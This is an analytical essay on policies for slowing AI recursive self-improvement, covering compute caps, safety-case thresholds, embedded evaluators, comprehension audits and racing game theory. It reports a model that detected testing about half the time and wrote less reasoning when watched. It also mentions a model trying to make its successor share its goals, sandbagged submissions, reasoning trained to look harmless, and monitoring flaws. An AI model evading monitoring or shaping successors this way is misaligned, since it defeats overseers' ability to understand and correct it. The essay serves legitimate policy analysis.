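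The AI Futures Project would impose strict compute caps by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The government would then measure progress, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the shares.

Auditors with extensive access to a company's systems would check how it used its chips, and whistleblowers could report violations. A company could still try to pass research off as another use of its chips, for example by selling computing services to a partner that generates training data and sends it back, or by training its next model on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from serving customers.

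A developer could also label ordinary research as safety work. The publication requirement is meant to discourage this by giving competitors free access to research the company paid for. But having to publish everything could make the safety research less useful, because researchers would avoid using the company's real training code. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a 5% minimum for published safety work and letting auditors approve exceptions.

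A company can also loosen a percentage cap legally by buying more chips. OpenAI's fleet, measured by the electricity it draws, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If its compute kept growing at that rate, 5% of it would equal 50% of the starting amount after about 25 months, because 3^(25/12) ≈ 10. The company would also need enough customers to use the other chips. Regulators could keep the cap from loosening by lowering the percentage or setting the cap as a number of chips.

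The strictest cap requires a company to use all its compute for outside customers, which stops frontier training. People could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and a company that expected the rule could generate data in advance for its next training run.

### Thresholds that require a safety case

A capability threshold lets development continue normally until a model reaches a stated level of ability. The developer then has to present a safety case before going further, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. All the companies METR had studied a year earlier used thresholds of this kind, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

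On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers share a set of thresholds limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI would measure a model's level using perplexity alongside other evaluations, because it considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability for each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for N tokens

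perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a threshold measure because it takes little compute to measure, changes gradually, and doesn't have a perfect score that models can reach, as a benchmark does. But scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and adjusts for how each model divides it into tokens. A developer could also lower its model's perplexity by training it on the test text, so an evaluator would need fresh or secret text. A developer that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold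 could instead submit a version that predicts text less well.

Perplexity can miss some of the improvements that matter most for self-improvement. An agent can become a much better researcher by rewriting its own scaffold, which leaves its weights, and therefore its perplexity, unchanged. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would have to detect these improvements with its other evaluations, but it did not say which ones it would use. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal also has no numerical threshold, timeline or body to enforce it.

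At the first threshold, OpenAI would require developers to show that they can monitor the model. Roughly, this means that overseers can tell from the model's actions and written reasoning what it is doing and why. OpenAI chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Results from GPT-6 Astra suggest this would be hard to show. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding threshold would need to specify in advance which test results would keep a model like Astra off the market.

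A developer might also make its model look easier to monitor than it is, for instance by training it to write harmless-looking reasoning. A regulator could require the developer to disclose whether it had done this, but would need auditors to confirm the answer.

The AI Futures Project describes a different trigger, based on the risk a company creates rather than the abilities of one model. Several outside organisations, with nearly as much access as an employee, would each estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe over a future period. The government would average these estimates and forbid the company to let the average exceed a limit, such as 1% a month.

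That limit is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

This is close to the roughly 40% the post gives as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. The post itself calls the limit "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

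### Caps or safety cases

According to the August post, safety cases are better than caps if the government can run them well. Lifland wrote in December that compute caps were more promising than blocking models case by case, and linked to a post arguing that safety cases were the wrong method "right now". These positions are compatible, because the August post also said that safety cases would need more preparation and be hard to do competently.

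The main argument for safety cases is that they slow development when it is most dangerous. A constant cap on research compute causes most of its delay early on, when models are less capable. Extra time is more valuable later, because mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. A waiting period allows faster progress than a cap at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones, but like a cap, it does not respond to evidence about a particular model.

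Safety cases also reward specific precautions. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor share its goals. A cap would slow the work but let the company keep using the model, whereas an assessor could refuse to approve the safety case until the company withdrew the model. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, or to spend more on monitoring, because either could win them permission to continue.

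All of this depends on the assessors being right, but they would have to estimate the danger of models that do not exist yet, while companies pressed them to report a low risk. They might also overlook dangers that arise outside the company, such as a rival stealing its powerful model. A government could also use safety cases to punish a company it disliked. Cheating on a compute cap leaves clearer evidence, because the only question is whether chips ran a prohibited job.

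Compute caps are the better choice for the next few years if safety assessments remain as unreliable as they were for Astra. Auditors can count chips even if they can't yet recognise a dangerous model. They would still need to judge which work counts as research, but a mistake there would allow some extra compute, which is less serious than the release of a dangerous model that could follow from a wrong safety case. A cap can't establish that a model is safe, so a government that relied on one would still have to improve its assessments while the cap was in force.

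The Institute for Progress proposes combining thresholds with incentives in the full report behind its August series on pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or new uses of existing AI. This would not slow anyone before the danger appeared, but the government would have to recognise in time that a threshold had been reached.

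### The cost of delay

Any effective limit also delays the benefits of later models. Fist and Khan list cures for diseases and cheap robotic labour among the possible gains, and warn against taking a slowdown lightly. The *ModelTalk* discussion raised the question of how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Seriously ill people have the most to lose, because a treatment that arrives a year late may not help them.

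One way to weigh a delay against the risk it reduces is to measure both in years of lost benefits from AI. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would deprive humanity of 50 years of those benefits. A four-month delay loses a third of a year, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.33/50, or about 0.7 percentage points. An 18-month pause would have to lower it by more than three percentage points. People who think a catastrophe would take away far more than 50 years of benefits would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk, while those who think limits don't reduce the risk would reject even a short one.

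The first reply is that most near-term benefits do not depend on new models. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, and that people could keep using them during a slowdown. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says that existing capabilities could support years of economic growth, given more data centres. A compute cap might even speed up that growth by moving chips from research to customers. The reply is weaker for a disease that only a much more capable model could help cure.

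Fist and Khan do not oppose pacing. However, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the second part of their series, they and their colleagues say they are not certain that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, especially since governments might regulate badly. They also worry about doing nothing, because disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

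They therefore want any measure to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and to have few downsides if the danger turns out not to be real. They also want it to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

A legal waiting period does fairly well by these standards. It leaves companies free to sell their models, and it does little harm if self-improvement turns out to be weak. Its main weakness is that the agency could misuse its discretion to extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version puts the cautious company at a small disadvantage. A tight compute cap does worse, because it slows harmless capability research as well as dangerous research.

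Critics also argue that a limit could make later progress more dangerous, because companies that keep accumulating chips and ideas while it is in force may advance very quickly once it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been. felipecalerof would reduce the danger with a cap that rises gradually. That would also help with timing, since a complete pause may come before researchers know enough to use the time well.

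Amodei rejects a pause mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If so, Amodei objects only to a pause that some of those countries don't join. Otherwise, his objection must rest on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely.

A partial slowdown may also give up less of a lead than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so losing a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. The compute used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year. A developer that halved its training compute once, then let it grow at that rate, would be at most six months behind its original schedule for compute.

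## Whether limits hold when rivals are racing and the work is hidden

The limits described so far work only if someone notices when a developer reaches them, outsiders can check that it complies, and its rivals face the same limits. People who expect the limits to fail doubt that these conditions will be met. Self-improvement proceeds in small steps, so there may be no point at which a developer has to ask for permission. It happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. And a developer or country that waits may lose to one that doesn't. These problems make one another worse, because nobody can enforce a limit without seeing violations, and a government that fears losing a race has little reason to look for them.

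### No obvious moment to refuse

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes the adoption of AI as a series of steps. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he put Anthropic on the third step and moving towards the fourth. On the third, automatic checks review the work and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands of them run while people "steer by intent". A company could move from the third step to the fourth by letting agents start slightly more of the work each week, and its board would not have an obvious decision to make in any particular week.

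Small steps can also get past a rule. Suppose a company has to report any model that is much riskier than the one before it, and each new model is 20% riskier than the last. No model triggers the rule, but after eight new models the risk is 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 times the original. If the company instead had to report any model at least twice as risky as the original, it would have to start reporting at the fourth.

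A fixed baseline requires agreement on what to measure, and researchers have struggled with that. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where Conitzer's working group had to list specific, achievable conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

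Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much better version of today's AI. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. Better cybersecurity might be enough preparation for the mildest of these outcomes but nearly useless for the most extreme.

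Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of the work AI does, but those figures don't set a limit by themselves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed a value at which it would stop.

However, a line can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins. A legal driving age, for example, does not mark the day a person becomes a safe driver. Conitzer notes that whether there is a sharp decision about RSI is partly up to people, who could create one by clearly defining a red line. Amodei wants to draw such a line with the waiting period, which would apply again to each significantly better model, so nobody would have to decide when RSI had begun. The argument from small steps is therefore a serious problem for rules that take effect only at one dramatic threshold, but much less of one for rules that apply all the time.

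### Outsiders inside the companies

A rule that applies continuously needs someone who can check compliance at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Under a waiting period, for example, a tester who receives only a finished model can't tell whether it spent the past month improving its successor, but someone with access to the company's job records could.

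OpenAI had tried a small version shortly before Amodei's essay. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

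Anthropic went further in October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

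METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture matters most for RSI, because architecture is part of the design of the next model, where a loop could make its largest changes. METR might be able to see that Claude led a project without seeing everything Claude designed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that only METR had reached the highest of three access levels, and that evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. It also lists Anthropic's four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator fits the independence condition poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI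 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI had made the same promise as Anthropic in September. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey, but its work covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety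 commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Roughly an employee's, with three exclusions | Its findings, and its opinion of any redactions |
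| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, including how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders, and they said these arrangements made it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. They have a grievance, but they also know what outside evaluators had been asking for.

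METR's November report on Anthropic's pace, from a separate project, shows both the value and the limits of access. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. No outsider could have established from released models alone that the company's pace had roughly doubled. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote, "We redacted a lot," and argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would show others how to go faster.

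That is a good reason to keep the information from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. By the end of 2026, METR probably had enough access at Anthropic to notice if the company broke its 14-day waiting period. Nobody had comparable access at OpenAI. Both companies had let evaluators in voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier companies to let them in.

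### Asking people to explain the work

Even an evaluator who sees everything needs a test for when people have lost control. Bodkin and colleagues proposed one in October 2026, which they call a comprehension audit. It tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with expert qualifications join the company for an extended period and learn its methods, much as new technical staff would.
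2. They follow research as it happens, including experiments, code changes and the use of compute, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose contributions to examine, some because of their importance or a warning sign and others at random. A contribution might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, however many agents worked on it.
4. They call in the people responsible at short notice and question them, for perhaps 90 minutes. Staff can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer.
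5. They grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the company has to respond.
6. A review board looks for trends across the audits and adjusts the standards.

To pass, the group needs at least one person who can answer each question about the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process. It also has to show reasonable care in interpreting the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers can't do that yet.

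A conditional pass allows a gap in a less important area, with a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap causes a failure. The contributors must then stop developing the work, and the company must pause any release or internal use of systems that depend on it, until the auditors verify that someone understands it. These restrictions continue during an appeal. A team that misses its audit is under the same restrictions until the meeting takes place. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

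Random selection means that auditors don't have to examine everything. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With f = 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. But if a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 would fail, 17 audits will catch only about four. The other 246 or so go ahead unless those four lead to action against the whole unit, so the penalties for repeated failure matter more than any single grade.

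Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were paying less attention, by examining code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved or that reviewers were using other methods. Open-source projects may also differ from company laboratories.

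The proposal's main advantage is that it sets a limit without measuring how capable a model is. A company with full RSI would violate that limit because no person could explain the work. So would a company that had one employee approve changes without understanding them, even though that would satisfy a simpler rule requiring human involvement. But nobody has tried the proposal, a team can understand a system and still be wrong about its safety, and the company's own managers would enforce the restrictions. It would also slow down a careful company.

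### When one side waits

Whether a company accepts that cost depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says that AI companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993.

Conitzer used a simple game to find out when it is true. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. Each loop also causes expected damage of r to both players. If the risks add up, two loops do twice the damage, and a player's payoffs are:

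| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| This player holds back | −r | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, so both players start if r is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above 1/2, that is less than the zero each would get if both held back. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

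Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which the risks do not add up. This would be the case if either every such loop ends humanity or none does, and nobody knows which. A second loop then adds no danger, so two loops do damage of r instead of 2r. The next table gives one player's payoff in each of his numerical examples.

| Case | Both start | Starts alone | Holds back alone | Both hold back |
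|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks do not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players start the loop and end up better off than if neither had. At r = 3/4, both still start, but they end up worse off than if neither had. At r = 3/2, if the risks are additive, neither starts, because running the loop harms even the player who runs it.

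In the last row, a player's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other holds back, holding back is better (0 compared with −1/2). If the other starts, the danger exists either way, so starting is better because it at least brings the benefit (−1/2 compared with −3/2). There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both start and one where both hold back.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles regardless, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks they would end up in this absurd position only through habit, because they had always lit small candles safely and carried on when only large ones were available. AI companies may similarly continue into RSI because everyone has always pushed ahead with less ambitious methods. This connects the argument from small steps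 to the argument from rivalry, since gradual progress makes each side expect the other to continue.

The payoffs also imply how much trust is necessary. Let q be the chance that the other player starts. When the risks do not add up, starting always pays 1 − r, and holding back pays −rq on average. Holding back is better if

q < 1 − 1/r.

At r = 3/2, a player should hold back only if q, the chance that the other starts, is below one third. At r = 10, it should hold back as long as q is below 90%. Embedded evaluators could help by giving each side a reason to lower its estimate of q.

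The game has no extra penalty for falling behind, which is what governments fear most. Suppose that holding back while the other player starts lowers a player's payoff by a further 1, with r = 3/2 and risks that add up. If the other starts, holding back now gives −5/2 and starting gives −2, so a player that would previously have held back in every case will now start too. If the other holds back, holding back is still better. Fear of losing therefore makes an agreement decisive where none was needed before. This supports part of the racing argument, but not the conclusion that agreements are pointless.

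In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for some weeks without a binding promise from anyone else, but Google released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

### How long the American lead is

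Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially when judged by whether Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves after catching up. Lifland gives no figure but thinks the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. These are informed judgements, and a lead in released models can differ from a lead in what companies use internally.

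If the United States slows down alone, it can gain no more time than the length of its lead, however much it slows. Suppose it leads China by nine months, American developers drop to half speed, and Chinese developers continue at the old American speed. China catches up after 18 months, during which the Americans do nine months' worth of work, so they have delayed their progress by nine months. If they drop to a quarter of their speed instead, China catches up after 12 months, and the Americans have done three months' worth of work. The delay is again nine months.

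In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The low end of his estimate of the lead over China is only half a year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would extend the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, preventing the theft of models, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American ones.

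The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on American progress. A company that learns which ideas work by watching the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down, so it slows down too. This is the best argument for Mowshowitz's view. Theft could have the opposite effect. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, the lead in models could disappear soon after training ends, although China would still need chips to run the stolen models. A delay that a company uses to secure its weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, might then protect more of the lead than it gives up.

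### Statements, talks and a draft treaty

An agreement with China would remove this limit, but the broadest diplomatic effort of 2026 did not include China or the United States. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and the European Commission. The leaders of Britain and France were not among them.

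The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, verify that developers meet them, and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

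The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that it does not explicitly call for a slowdown either. Testing before deployment could also miss models that companies use only internally. The proposed institution is more relevant because a limit on RSI would need verification above all, but the institution could not verify much unless the two countries that lead in AI took part.

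Those two countries made some progress separately. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Axios reported that the governments had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Such a channel can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not show whether either side is running a self-improvement loop.

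Neither government had accepted a slower pace. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump still saw AI as a race to win, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan combines cooperation with tighter export controls. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position if the United States ever wants a treaty. That works only if the United States is willing to relax some of them in return, because China gains nothing from accepting limits if the controls stay in place regardless.

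Lifland gives two examples of the agreement he wants, Plan A and Plan S. Plan S is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. To check compliance, the parties would track AI chips and verify what people use them for. The treaty would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

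The cap is easier to check than the ban on research, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. But the cap would loosen as algorithms improved. If their efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a developer could do within the same cap what once took nine times as much computation. The treaty therefore depends on the ban on research, which is much harder to verify. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold can run on a few chips, and improved code is easier to hide than a data centre. The researchers who drafted the treaty accept that new methods could weaken it and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

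### For and against a full pause

Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. The benefits are personal for him, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the value of extra time depends on what researchers can study. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares doing so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he wants development to continue slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

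That argument supports slowing down now more clearly than it supports continuing to build. If current models are as informative as Amodei says, researchers could study them for a long time during a pause. To argue for continuing to build, he also has to claim that each new generation will show problems that the present one can't. This is plausible, since models have developed new kinds of misbehaviour as they improved, but it also means researchers would discover some problems only after building the models that have them.

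Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project hope that an immediate pause would show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American developers would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. They don't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

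Most of the disagreement comes from that estimate. If making AI safe enough would take an extra year or two of work, a country with a lead of nine months to a year could gain much of that time by itself, and a pause that risks the lead looks reckless. If it would take ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, so an international agreement is the only way to get the time and may be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

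They also disagree about how China would respond. In the version of Conitzer's game with two stable outcomes, a pause by one side helps because it makes the other side more confident that holding back is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pause achieves nothing because the other side does better by going ahead whatever the first side does. The Chinese government would have a reason to pause too if it saw RSI mainly as a danger to itself, but a reason to exploit the pause if it saw RSI mainly as a route to power.

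If the American lead is short, a failed attempt at a pause would use up much of it. With a nine-month lead, a six-month pause that China ignored would leave three months, and American developers could then slow down very little before losing the lead. A six-week pause would use up only a sixth of it. An American government that wanted to test China's intentions could start with a short pause and extend it only if China agreed to inspections of its data centres.
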